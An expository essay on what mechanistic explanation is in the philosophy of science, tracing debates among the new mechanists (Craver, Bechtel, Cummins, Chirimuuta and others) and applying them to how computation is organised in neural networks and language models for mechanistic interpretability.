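# Mechanistic explanation and how computation is organised in neural networks

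## What a mechanistic explanation is

A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by identifying its working parts, what each part does, and how they are arranged to produce the behaviour together. Biologists explain protein synthesis this way, and neuroscientists do the same for memory. Since the 1990s, a group of philosophers of science called the new mechanists has studied what such explanations contain and what makes them good. More recently, computer scientists have begun to look for mechanistic explanations of artificial neural networks, programs that acquire their abilities through training and whose inner workings nobody wrote down in advance. This research is called mechanistic interpretability.

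### From a clock to a definition

In a pendulum clock, a falling weight turns a train of gears, which would spin freely if nothing held them back. The last gear, the escape wheel, has teeth that meet two small catches called pallets, which rock with the pendulum. Each swing frees one tooth, so the gears turn by a fixed amount and the hands move forward. As the tooth slips past, it pushes the pallet, and this push replaces the energy the pendulum has lost to friction. Then the other pallet catches the wheel, and the cycle repeats.

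Philosophers call the thing to be explained the phenomenon, which here is the steady advance of the hands. The parts are the weight, gears, escape wheel, pallets, pendulum and hands. Their activities include pulling, turning, catching and pushing. The organisation is the arrangement of these parts and activities in space, time and causal order. The parts keep time only if the pallets sit within reach of the teeth, the release comes once per swing, and the pendulum and the escape wheel act on each other.

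The phenomenon being explained also determines what belongs to the mechanism. Many clocks have a hammer that strikes the hour, which is part of the mechanism for chiming but not of the mechanism for keeping time. A mechanism is always a mechanism of some phenomenon, a principle philosophers sometimes call Glennan's law, after Stuart Glennan.

Glennan and others have also proposed a "minimal" definition that most new mechanists now accept. On this definition, a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts "whose activities and interactions are organized so as to be responsible for" it. The wording is deliberately loose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) explains, it doesn't mention regularity, so it includes mechanisms that work only once or occasionally. It also doesn't mention purpose, so it includes mechanisms that serve no end. In the greenhouse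 effect, for example, the atmosphere lets sunlight in and absorbs the infrared radiation that the Earth sends back, and we don't have to suppose that the atmosphere has a purpose.

Earlier definitions were stricter. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) described mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Their examples came from molecular biology and neurobiology. In one, a neuron releases molecules that diffuse across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the next neuron and change its electrical state. They wanted each arrow in a diagram from A to B to C to stand for a definite activity, such as binding or diffusing, so an arrow whose activity is unknown marks something still unexplained.

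Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation* (2005), objected that the talk of start and finish keeps attention on linear processes, whereas a mechanism inside a larger one responds to its surroundings continuously. They define a mechanism as "a structure performing a function" by means of its parts, their operations and their organisation. Their example is the heart. Its chambers contract and relax, its valves stop blood from flowing backwards, and the timing of these operations lets the heart pump blood.

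Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition is the only one of the three that includes "function". Machamer and colleagues discuss functions, as the roles that parts and activities play in a mechanism, but not in their definition. Philosophers disagree about what a function is, and some think it depends on how a part came to exist. The minimal definition is therefore more convenient for neural networks, because a researcher can use it to describe how a network produces an output without first deciding whether any part of the network is there for a purpose.

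### How something works and how it came about

"Responsible for" can refer to two relations, which the philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished in 1984. An etiological explanation gives the causes that led to something, while a constitutive explanation gives the parts and organisation that underlie it.

When someone heats a balloon and it expands, the etiological explanation is that its temperature rose. The constitutive explanation is that heating raises the average kinetic energy of the gas molecules inside, so their collisions push harder on the balloon's skin and stretch it. The ideal gas law, *PV = nRT*, relates pressure *P*, volume *V*, amount of gas *n* and temperature *T* through a constant *R*, so at a fixed pressure the volume grows in proportion to the temperature. The law predicts the expansion well, but it doesn't answer the constitutive question, since it amounts to a precise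 statement that gases expand when heated. Philosophers call this kind of description a phenomenal model, which relates inputs to outputs but leaves out the internal causes that link them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the law may still be informative to someone who only wants to know what set off the expansion. Some philosophers go further and deny that explaining a capacity always requires internal detail.

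The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science draws the same distinction for episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's own past. An explanation of how children develop it includes the growth of two brain regions, the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex, as well as outside influences such as the way parents and children interact. An explanation of how people encode such memories has to divide the capacity into smaller tasks, identify the parts that carry them out, and show how those parts work together. A parent may belong in the first explanation but not the second, because a parent is a cause of the child's capacity and not a part of it. A brain region can belong in both, since its growth helps the capacity develop and it also carries out one of the tasks.

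### Levels

The parts of a mechanism often have mechanisms of their own. To explain episodic memory, a researcher might look for separate mechanisms of encoding, storage and retrieval. They might then find that the brain encodes the order of events differently from their location, so encoding must itself be divided into parts, which adds another level to the explanation.

In *Levels*, Craver distinguishes his sense of "level" from its many other meanings in science. In his sense, one thing is at a lower level than another when it is a working part of it. Levels therefore exist only within a particular mechanism. An elephant's heart is at a lower level than the elephant, but a puffin's heart is not at a lower level than an elephant, even though it is much smaller. Not every slice of a thing counts as a working part. Craver points out that one could divide his dog Spike into a front quarter,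 a hindquarter and two midsections of about equal length, but those slices do not correspond to anything the dog does. Working parts contribute to some activity of the whole, so a different activity may call for a different division.

We still need a higher-level explanation even when we have a lower-level one. Bechtel and Abrahamsen describe a cascade of explanations, in which mechanisms at successive levels account for different phenomena. For example, explaining how heart muscle contracts does not explain how the heart moves blood in one direction, which also depends on the valves and the timing of the contractions.

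### Where these ideas came from

The idea that complex systems can be divided into levels owes much to the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon. His *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) described nearly decomposable systems, whose parts form groups that interact strongly within themselves and weakly with each other. Simon's example was a perfectly insulated building with fairly good insulation between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room even out within hours, while differences between rooms take days to even out. An observer can therefore study each room almost on its own over the short run, and describe each room by a single temperature over the long run.

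Simon also used a story about two watchmakers to argue that such systems should be common. Both make watches with 1,000 parts. Hora builds his from stable subassemblies of about ten parts. Tempus doesn't, so his unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. Simon calculated that if the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus takes about four thousand times as long as Hora to make a watch. He did not take the number seriously as an estimate for biology, but he thought that complex forms evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms.

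In the mid-twentieth century, the leading philosophical account of explanation held that to explain an event was to derive it from laws of nature. The account gave parts no special role. Critics objected that some derivations are not explanations. One can derive the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. Salmon answered that explanations place things in the causal structure of the world, although he developed this view for etiological explanation and left constitutive explanation largely undeveloped. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993) described how scientists find mechanisms. They divide a capacity into sub-tasks, try to assign each one to a part of the system, and revise how they have divided both the capacity and the system when the assignment fails. Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007)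 used cases from neuroscience to work out standards for constitutive explanation. By then the new mechanists had a vocabulary for organs, cells and brains, which later writers applied to artificial networks.

### What a neural network consists of

The basic element of an artificial neural network is the unit, also called a neuron. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds the results together with one more stored number (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice replaces every negative total with zero. With two inputs the output is

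*a* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*).

Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the brightness of the left and right of two neighbouring pixels, the weights are 1 and −1, and the bias is 0. If the left pixel has brightness 0.9 and the right one 0.2, the output is 0.7. If the two values are swapped, the output is 0. The unit therefore responds to an edge with the bright side on the left.

The unit's output is its activation. Once training is over, the weights stay fixed, and the network computes new activations for every input.

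Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as input. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), describes a network that classifies images. Small grids of weights slide across the picture and detect local patterns. Early layers respond to edges, lines and curves, later layers respond to more complex shapes, and a final step turns the last layer's numbers into a probability for each class. Rabiza applies the new mechanists' scheme to this network by treating the units, grids and layers as entities and the operations on them as activities.

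Most large language models use another design, the transformer. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a long list of numbers, a vector. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running sum with one copy at each position in the text. Every layer takes the stream as its input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Engineers speak of layers "reading from" and "writing to" the stream. At any one position, the vector at the end is

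*x*(end) = *x*(start) + the sum of everything that the layers added.

A typical layer adds to the stream in two ways. A block of units like those described above works on each position separately, while attention heads move information between positions. For a given position, an attention head scores that position and each earlier one, then turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. It averages information from those positions in those proportions and adds the result to the stream. In "The keys to the cabinet", a head could bring the information that "keys" is plural forward to the last word, where the model has to predict "are" rather than "is". After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

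The weights come from training. They start out as random numbers, and the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability *p* to the token that really comes next. The loss, a measure of error, is −log *p*: about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The training program then works out, for every weight at once, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. This quantity is the gradient, and the program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

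new *w* = old *w* − *η* × (change in loss per unit change in *w*),

where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the slope for some weight is 2 and *η* is 0.01, the weight goes down by 0.02. Repeated over enormous quantities of text, this procedure, gradient descent, produces a model that predicts well. Nobody tells any particular unit or head what to do, and as Rabiza notes, the designers often do not foresee the roles that the components end up with.

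### Why access to the weights is not enough

Anyone with a copy of a network can look up every weight and record every activation, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, but this information does not by itself explain the network's behaviour. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, contrast a language model with a clock, whose mechanism one can watch at work by opening the case. One could in principle write down a language model as a single enormous mathematical function, but this would not explain why the model behaves as it does in a given situation. They call it a fallacy to treat descriptions such as "it multiplies matrices" or "it predicts the next token" as if they settled what mechanisms are at work.

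A full list of a network's weights is complete, unlike the gas law, which leaves out the inside of the balloon altogether. It is closer to a record of the position and speed of every molecule in the balloon. That record in some sense contains the explanation of the expansion, but a reader would still have to discover that the molecules' average energy matters here and the path of any single molecule does not. Someone likewise has to find out which of a network's many quantities affect the phenomenon in question, and how they combine.

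This is hard partly because of size. In a single layer, a block of 16,384 units that reads from and writes to a stream of 4,096 numbers has about 134 million weights, because each unit has 4,096 for reading and 4,096 for writing. The layer's attention heads add more. The two-pixel unit was easy to understand because its inputs had a known meaning, whereas a unit in the twentieth layer takes in numbers that earlier layers have computed, and nobody knows beforehand what those numbers stand for. Rabiza remarks that single units do simple arithmetic, but that looking at them in isolation doesn't show how they contribute to the behaviour of the whole network. Units also switch on and off, so a weight attached to a unit whose output is zero has no effect for that input but may have a large effect for the next.

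Engineers divide a neural network into parts such as layers, heads and units, but these divisions don't show how computation is organised after training. Training may spread one task over many heads or involve one unit in several tasks.

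## Whether explaining a capacity requires describing internal organisation

The ideal gas law predicts a balloon's expansion but leaves out the molecules that produce it. Many new mechanists use cases like this to argue that explaining how a system does something requires describing at least part of its internal organisation. Other philosophers think this requirement rules out good explanations in psychology, neuroscience and physics. The dispute matters for neural networks because measuring what a network does is much easier than finding out how it does it.

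### The case for the requirement

In a comedy by Molière, a would-be doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, add an example from neuroscience, the claim that the hippocampus encodes memories because it has the function of encoding memories. Both claims restate what they are meant to explain. A mathematical description of a capacity is more useful because it specifies exactly what needs explaining, but if it covers only inputs and outputs, it too restates the capacity without explaining it. Siegel and Craver regard this as close to a truism, because a phenomenon cannot explain itself.

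Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this idea into a test for models called the model-to-mechanism mapping condition, or 3M. It requires each variable in the model to stand for a component, activity, property or organisational feature of the mechanism behind the phenomenon. It also requires the dependencies among those variables to correspond to causal relations among the components. So if *y* depends on *x* in the model's equations, whatever *x* stands for must affect whatever *y* stands for.

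One of their examples is the difference-of-Gaussians model of vision. A ganglion cell, which sends signals from the eye to the brain, typically fires more when light falls on the centre of a small patch of the retina and less when light falls on the ring around it. The model subtracts a wide bell curve from a narrow one:

response to a spot at distance *x* = *A* exp(−*x*²/*r*²) − *B* exp(−*x*²/*R*²), with *R* larger than *r*.

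With *A* = 1, *r* = 1, *B* = 0.1 and *R* = 3, a spot at the centre raises the response by 0.9, and a spot two units away lowers it by about 0.05. The curve may fit recordings well, but on its own it is a phenomenal model, because nothing in it corresponds to a part of the retina. It begins to meet the mapping condition if the narrow curve stands for excitation from the receptors in line with the cell, and the wide one for inhibition from cells that spread sideways. An experimenter could then block those cells and see whether the negative ring disappears.

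Critics took 3M to demand as much detail as possible. They had some reason to, because Kaplan wrote in 2011 that a more accurate and detailed model explains better, other things being equal. Craver and Kaplan rejected that reading in 2020. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their weaker thesis as "some details are necessary". On this view, a constitutive explanation must convey some information about the mechanism, but it can leave out most of the detail and include idealisations. This requirement is much easier to meet, and harder to reject, than a demand for as much detail as possible.

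The requirement also covers only constitutive explanations. Siegel and Craver accept the gas law in an etiological explanation of why a balloon popped, because it shows how the volume would have differed at another temperature. They use the distinction to answer Michael Rescorla, who objected that mechanists would have to dismiss Bayesian models of perception. Such a model predicts what people will see by combining the light on the retina with their prior expectations. Mechanists accept it as an explanation of why John sees a green circle, because it identifies the causes, namely the light and the experience that formed his expectations. But it doesn't explain why the visual system behaves roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, because it only describes that behaviour.

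A model can describe a system's internal parts incorrectly. Mechanists therefore distinguish how-possibly explanations, which describe parts that could produce the phenomenon, from how-actually explanations, which describe the parts that do. They also distinguish schemas from sketches. "DNA → RNA → protein" is a schema, because biologists can fill in each arrow with known steps. A sketch has gaps that nobody can fill yet, and writers often cover them with words such as "activate" or "inhibit". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the difference between schemas and sketches as one of degree.

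### The look-up table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block attacked the view that intelligence is simply the ability to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and store them all in a machine. When a person types a sentence, the machine searches for a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person answers, the machine searches for a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth. The machine would converse as well as its programmers, but Block thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the list.

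Nobody could build this machine. Even if only twenty words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be about 10¹³⁰ conversations of a hundred words, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block needed the machine only to be conceivable, because he was arguing against a claim about what intelligence is.

Not everyone shares Block's intuition about the toaster, but his example still supports the point that systems with very different internal organisation can have the same pattern of inputs and outputs. We therefore can't tell from even a full description of that pattern how a system is organised internally. The machine in Block's example has a mechanism, consisting of a store and a search procedure, and an explanation of its replies would describe both. The arithmetic suggests that a real system that converses well is not a look-up table, since a system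 small enough to exist must use a more compact method.

Two calculators can give the same answers but fail differently when damaged, because they work differently inside. Suppose both add any two whole numbers from 0 to 99. One stores all 10,000 answers, while the other adds the units, carries a one if necessary, and then adds the tens. Damaging one entry in the table spoils only that answer, but if the second calculator can no longer carry from the units, the 4,500 answers that need that carry come out ten too low. Researchers have also found two trained networks that add by different methods.

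### Functional analysis without known parts

Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that we explain a capacity by analysing it into simpler capacities and showing how they combine. An assembly line can build a complicated product because each station performs a simple task and the stations work in a fixed order. Each of these simple capacities belongs to a separate part of the line, but Cummins denied that this is always so. In a later book he gave the example of multiplying 27 by 32, which breaks down into steps such as multiplying 2 by 7 and adding single digits. As far as anyone knew, these were capacities of the whole person, not of separate parts of the brain. The analysis still seems to explain how someone who can do the simple steps and knows the procedure can multiply the larger numbers.

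Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, made a similar case for cognitive models, such as psychologists' models of memory or object recognition. Like models of mechanisms, these have components connected by arrows, but modellers choose each component for its function, and the components may not match the way the brain is organised. Some models contain elements that could not exist. In a 1992 model of object recognition, special links synchronise distant units at effectively infinite speed so that the model can group features belonging to the same part of an object. Weiskopf argued that cognitive models can still meet the standards for good explanations. *Integrative modeling and the role of neural constraints* (Weiskopf 2016) describes them as causal models whose elements are defined by their functions. Such a model explains a capacity only if the systems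 it depicts could produce that capacity's pattern of causes and effects.

Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience*, replied that functional analyses are sketches of mechanisms that leave out some of the structure. Once researchers fill in the missing structure, the sketch becomes a full mechanistic explanation. Piccinini called functional analyses "just elliptical mechanistic explanations" in *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*. If someone remembers by encoding, storing and retrieving, something in that person must do the encoding, and what the brain contains limits which sub-tasks it can perform. On this view, psychologists and neuroscientists describe different aspects of the same mechanism.

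The reply is strong against an analysis that does nothing more than give the right outputs. One person may multiply 27 by 32 by adding 27 × 2 and 27 × 30, and another by adding 32 × 25 and 32 × 2. Both methods give 864, but each analysis is correct only for someone who takes those steps. But a psychologist could use errors and response times to find out which steps a person takes, without knowing where in the brain they happen. Cummins could then say that the explanation is complete as psychology, while Piccinini and Craver would call it a good sketch.

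The mechanists' reply can be read in two ways, and both have problems. If any real sequence of causal steps counts as a mechanism, hardly anyone denies that capacities have mechanisms, and requiring explanations to describe them is much less interesting. If a mechanism needs parts that researchers can identify independently of the steps, the requirement excludes explanations that psychologists accept. Weiskopf's side also has an unsolved problem. In *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*, he leaves open how far psychological and neural models can diverge, and how to reconcile them when they conflict over the causes at work.

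### Explanation by efficiency

A different objection starts from a finding about the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Many cells there respond best to a bar at one orientation. If an experimenter lays a horizontal bar across a vertical one, a cell that prefers vertical bars responds less than it did to the vertical bar alone. In 1992 David Heeger accounted for this with a model in which the circuit divides each cell's response by the activity around it, an operation called divisive normalisation:

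normalised response = *E* / (*σ*² + sum of *E* over the local population),

where *E* is the drive that a cell receives and *σ*² is a constant. Suppose *σ*² is 5 and a vertical bar gives the vertical cell a drive of 10, with no other cell active. The response is 10/15, or about 0.67. A horizontal bar that gives a neighbouring cell a drive of 10 raises the sum to 20, and the vertical cell's response falls to 10/25, or 0.4.

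Carandini and Heeger suggested a biological circuit for this division in 1994, but later recordings did not support it, and drugs that block the relevant kind of inhibition did not remove the effect. The same equation was also found to fit data on smell in invertebrates, on hearing and on visual attention, although several different circuits apparently carry out the computation. Carandini and Heeger later described normalisation as a canonical neural computation, a standard operation that brains use in many places.

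The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argued in 2014 that such computations have their own kind of explanation, which appeals to efficiency. Neighbouring visual cells often respond to related features of a scene, so their signals partly repeat one another. In simulations, normalisation makes the responses more independent, so the same cells can transmit more information. This explains why normalisation turns up in so many places. The explanation also implies that a different form of normalisation would be best if natural images had different statistics. A detailed account of any one circuit would miss what the circuits have in common, so in Chirimuuta's view adding detail would make this explanation worse.

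Wajnerman Paz (2017) accepted that Chirimuuta's argument supports some form of pluralism. He nevertheless maintained that all explanations in this field are at least partly mechanistic, and that every phenomenon with an explanation has a purely mechanistic one. The normalisation equation gives him some support because it describes organisation. In Heeger's model, neighbouring cells reduce one another's responses, and Siegel and Craver count a model that represents organisation as a constitutive explanation even when it omits the particular neural parts. The efficiency benefit is also the same for every circuit that normalises, so it cannot explain how any one of them does the division. Chirimuuta can accept this, since she wanted to explain why the computation is so widespread.

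### Minimal, dynamical and topological models

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argued in 2014 that some models, which they call minimal models, explain by showing that most details make no difference. In the best-known case, as a fluid approaches its critical temperature *T*c, the difference in density between liquid and gas shrinks in proportion to (*T*c − *T*)^β. The exponent β is about 0.33 for fluids as different as neon and methane, and some magnets follow the same rule. Physicists account for the match with renormalisation, a technique that repeatedly averages over small-scale detail and shows that the exponent is the same across a class of systems. A crude grid whose sites are either full or empty belongs to the same class as methane. Batterman and Rice hold that the grid explains methane's behaviour because of the renormalisation result, not because it resembles methane.

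Mechanists can answer that a system must meet conditions to belong to the class, including having a particular number of spatial dimensions and short-range forces between neighbours. These are facts about how parts interact, though very abstract ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether minimal models are compatible with 3M.

Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, applied Batterman's account to neurons. Neurons with quite different ion channels can all start firing very slowly and speed up smoothly as the input current grows. Mathematicians can transform the equations for all these neurons into one simple equation that holds near the point where firing begins. Ross argued that this equation explains the shared pattern and that the mechanists' framework cannot accommodate the explanation. Her case is harder for mechanists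 than a model with missing details, because describing one neuron's channels would not help explain why the others behave the same way.

Other dynamical models have less in their favour. Someone who moves both index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speeds up will find that they suddenly switch to moving as mirror images. Haken, Kelso and Bunz modelled this in 1985 with an equation for φ, the difference in phase between the fingers:

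rate of change of φ = −*a* sin φ − 2*b* sin 2φ.

The mirror pattern (φ = 0) is always stable, while the parallel pattern (φ = π) is stable only as long as *b* is more than a quarter of *a*. The model assumes that *b*/*a* falls as the fingers speed up, so the parallel pattern eventually becomes unstable. The model correctly predicts that timing becomes unsteady just before the fingers switch to the mirror pattern.

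Some philosophers hold that successful prediction of this kind is enough for explanation, a position Kaplan and Craver call predictivism. But a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. Gervais discusses this as the "mere description" worry, that a dynamical model may only let us infer future states from known regularities. Under 3M, the finger equation counts as phenomenal because *a* and *b* don't stand for any known part of the nervous system. That seems right if we want to know how the brain makes the switch. The equation does help explain why the switch happened when it did, because it identifies the increase in speed as the cause.

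Topological explanations account for a system's behaviour by its pattern of connections. Eighteenth-century Königsberg had seven bridges joining four areas of land, and Leonhard Euler proved that no walk could cross each bridge exactly once. A walker who enters an area must also leave it, so every area except the first and last needs an even number of bridges, and in Königsberg all four had an odd number. Some neuroscientists hope to explain features of brains from their wiring in a similar way. Mechanists reply that a wiring diagram explains a brain's behaviour only if its points stand for working parts and its lines for real influences, in which case it describes organisation. A diagram of which regions are active together would not qualify, because two regions may be active together only because a third drives both. This reply is convincing for brains but less so for Königsberg, where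 the impossibility follows from arithmetic once the layout is fixed and doesn't depend on the activity of any part.

### Scaling curves and behavioural tests

Machine learning has a counterpart to the gas law. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss (the average error in predicting text) fell roughly in proportion to *N*^(−0.076), where *N* is the number of weights. A model with ten times as many weights had a loss about 16 per cent lower, as long as it had enough data and training.

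Size can explain why one of these models predicts text better than another. The researchers set the sizes, so the scaling curve shows how changing a model's size affects its error. But the curve does not explain how a model chooses "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", because it relates size to average error without describing the processing in between. For this question, it is a phenomenal model. It also does not explain why the loss falls at this rate, just as the gas law does not explain why gases expand.

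A behavioural test comes closer to the capacity, since it records what a model does with particular inputs. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, accept that success at a task does not reveal the method, because most tasks have many possible solutions. But they consider the contrast between behavioural and mechanistic research misleading. Behavioural studies find the phenomena that need explaining. Careful tests of unusual cases and patterns of failure can also favour one hypothesis about the mechanism over another. If nearly all of a network's wrong answers to addition problems were ten too low, we would have good evidence that it has a carrying step that sometimes fails. We would still not know which part of the network does the carrying, so our explanation would be a sketch. A benchmark score is weaker evidence because it counts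 the errors without recording what they have in common.

### When a network explains the brain

Neuroscientists also use networks as models of the ventral visual stream, the brain areas that handle object recognition. They show the same images to an animal and to a network trained to recognise objects, and try to predict each neuron's response from a weighted sum of the activations in one of the network's layers. They fit the weights on some images and test them on others. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues report in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* that such predictions can be far better than those of traditional models, even for unfamiliar kinds of image. Researchers disagree about whether the networks explain how the ventral visual stream works.

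A weighted sum of thousands of network activations can match a neuron's activity even if no unit in the network plays that neuron's role, so good prediction doesn't settle whether the network and the brain are organised alike. But no model matches its target in every respect. Nobody thinks that a brain area has exactly as many neurons as a layer has units, and a modeller may claim that the brain has the same order of processing stages as the network without claiming that it learns in the same way. Colaço and colleagues judge a model by whether it is accurate about the features that the modeller attributes to the brain.

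If a network's successive layers correspond to successive brain areas, then recordings from early areas should fit best into early layers. Sexton and Love (2022) tested this by mapping brain activity onto a network's activations and measuring how well the network could still categorise images. Even activity from early areas supported the network's performance only when they mapped it onto a late layer. This is evidence against the claim that layers and areas match in order, although other claims about the same network could still be true.

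Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that certain networks are good mechanistic models of the brain. They propose 3M++, a stricter version of the mapping condition. The model must be abstract but detailed enough to run, and researchers must map it to a brain by the principles they already use to map one animal's brain to another's. Neurons in two monkeys do not match one to one, so it would be unreasonable to expect a network's units to match a monkey's neurons that way. A companion paper adds an argument from the constraints that a task places on any system that performs it. The mapping standard is a fair test of similarity, but it may not be enough to establish a shared mechanism. Common ancestry gives us a separate reason to expect the same mechanism in two monkeys, but not in a monkey and a network.

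Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that researchers have sacrificed understanding for accuracy. For nearly three decades, they decoded intended arm movements from the motor cortex with a simple model in which each neuron counts as a vote for its preferred direction. The model assumes that preferred directions are spread evenly, which is now thought to be false, but scientists could easily see how a change in firing would alter the decoded movement. Artificial networks predict neural activity much more accurately, but even their builders often cannot follow how they reach a prediction.

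This complaint differs from the one about mapping, because a network could have the right organisation and still be too complicated for anyone to follow. Colaço and colleagues make a related distinction between not understanding a model and not understanding how it corresponds to the brain. If mechanistic interpretability succeeded, it would help researchers understand the model, but they would still need separate evidence for its correspondence to the brain.

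Linguists have a similar debate about whether language models explain human language. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, argue that these models offer how-possibly explanations but not yet how-actually ones. They compare language models with Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which two kinds of token on a grid move until, say, a third of their neighbours are of their own kind. The tokens end up segregated, so segregation does not require strong prejudice, even if the model fits no real city. Similarly, a network that learns grammar without some innate constraint is evidence that learning grammar does not require that constraint. To provide a how-actually explanation, a model would have to take the same type of input as people, broadly predict their behaviour and share some structure with the brain. Suzuki and Sugawara find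 that current models fall short of these requirements.

Even the how-possibly claim needs care, because language models learn from thousands of times more words than a child hears. If a linguist claims that children could not learn grammar from what they hear without innate help, a network that learns grammar from that much text does not refute the claim.

### Making the question exact

When someone claims that a model is explanatory, Siegel and Craver ask what it is supposed to explain, and Colaço and colleagues call the unqualified question of whether deep networks explain the visual system ill-posed. What explains a language model's ability to add also depends on the question. Someone who asks why it adds better than its predecessor may only need to know that it is larger. Someone who asks why so many different models learn to add may only need to know that sums are common in their training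 text and that a general method takes fewer resources than storing a table of sums. But an explanation of how this model gets from the digits of 37 and 48 to 85 has to describe what happens inside the model between input and output. These answers are compatible, and much of the dispute over phenomenal models and efficiency comes from treating the three questions as one.

Making the question more exact does not resolve every disagreement. Cummins and his mechanist critics can agree that they want to know how a person multiplies 27 by 32, and still disagree about whether a correct list of steps fully answers the question. *Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument* traces this to a disagreement about what a task is. If carrying a one is the same task in a head, on paper and in a machine, then an analysis into tasks is a distinct kind of explanation, but if a task is just what certain parts do,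 the analysis is an unfinished description of those parts. A more exact question also does not settle whether Euler's proof counts as an explanation or whether people must be able to understand an explanation, because these are disagreements about explanation itself.

The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow when the question is how a particular network adds. To say in a functional analysis that the network adds the units and then carries is already to make a claim about its internal steps, which would be false if the network looked up the answer in a table. Both sides therefore need evidence that the network performs these steps, but they disagree about whether the explanation is complete before someone has found the parts that perform them.

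## Which parts a neural network should be divided into

To show that a network adds numbers by carrying, a researcher has to find something in the network that does the carrying. Layers, attention heads and units are the obvious places to look, but training may not have given each of them a single job. So researchers have tried other kinds of parts, including some that exist only as patterns across many units. In late 2026, they were again debating whether single neurons are good parts to use.

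### Decomposition and localisation

Bechtel and Richardson use the term "decomposition and localisation" for matching the sub-tasks of a capacity to the parts of a system. For addition, the sub-tasks might be adding the units digits, carrying, and adding the tens, and the parts might be attention heads. If ablating one head (removing its contribution) makes the answers ten too low in exactly the problems that need a carry, that head probably does the carrying. If no head behaves like this, the network may use different sub-tasks, such as estimating the rough size of the sum and working out its last digit separately. Or a group of heads, or something smaller than a head, may do the carrying. The researcher then revises the list of sub-tasks or the list of parts and tries again.

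Localising a capacity explains very little unless we also decompose it into component operations. Around 1800 the anatomist Franz Joseph Gall assigned whole faculties, such as caution and love of one's offspring, to separate organs in the brain. He was wrong about the organs, but even if he had been right, he would have known where caution happens but not how the brain produces it.

In a survey of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, Sharkey, Chughtai, Batson and colleagues (2025) say that reverse-engineering a network starts with decomposing it into parts, followed by describing what each part does and checking the description. Decomposition works well only if the network is nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, meaning that interactions are stronger within parts than between them. Suppose that raising unit A by 1 changes unit B by 0.4 but changes units C and D by only 0.01 each.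 A researcher can then study A and B as a pair and ignore C and D with little error. If all the effects were 0.4, there would be no more reason to group A with B than with C.

But small effects can add up. If a thousand outside units each raise B by 0.01, together they raise it by 10, far more than A does. Near decomposability therefore depends on the combined effect of everything the researcher leaves out. Simon expected it in systems that grow from stable subassemblies, but gradient descent adjusts all of a network's weights at once, so his argument doesn't carry over directly. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether a trained network is nearly decomposable, and into which parts.

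### Neurons and attention heads

Single neurons have a clear advantage as parts because a layer applies its non-linear function, such as replacing negative totals with zero, to each neuron separately. The division into neurons therefore affects the computation. Some neurons in image classifiers also respond to a recognisable property, such as a curve at a certain angle. But others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to things that seem unrelated. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google released in 2014. The neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

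Neurons in language models looked even less promising. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic rated neurons in a small language model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0 because the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project the same year counted only about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

An attention head is larger than a neuron, and some heads seem to have one main job. But a head moves a whole vector from one position to another, often a hundred numbers or more, so it can carry several kinds of information. In "The keys to the cabinet", a head could carry forward both the fact that "keys" is plural and the fact that "keys" is the subject. The same head could do something quite different in a line of computer code. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that neurons, heads and layers are all inadequate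 units of explanation, because none of them reliably matches a single function.

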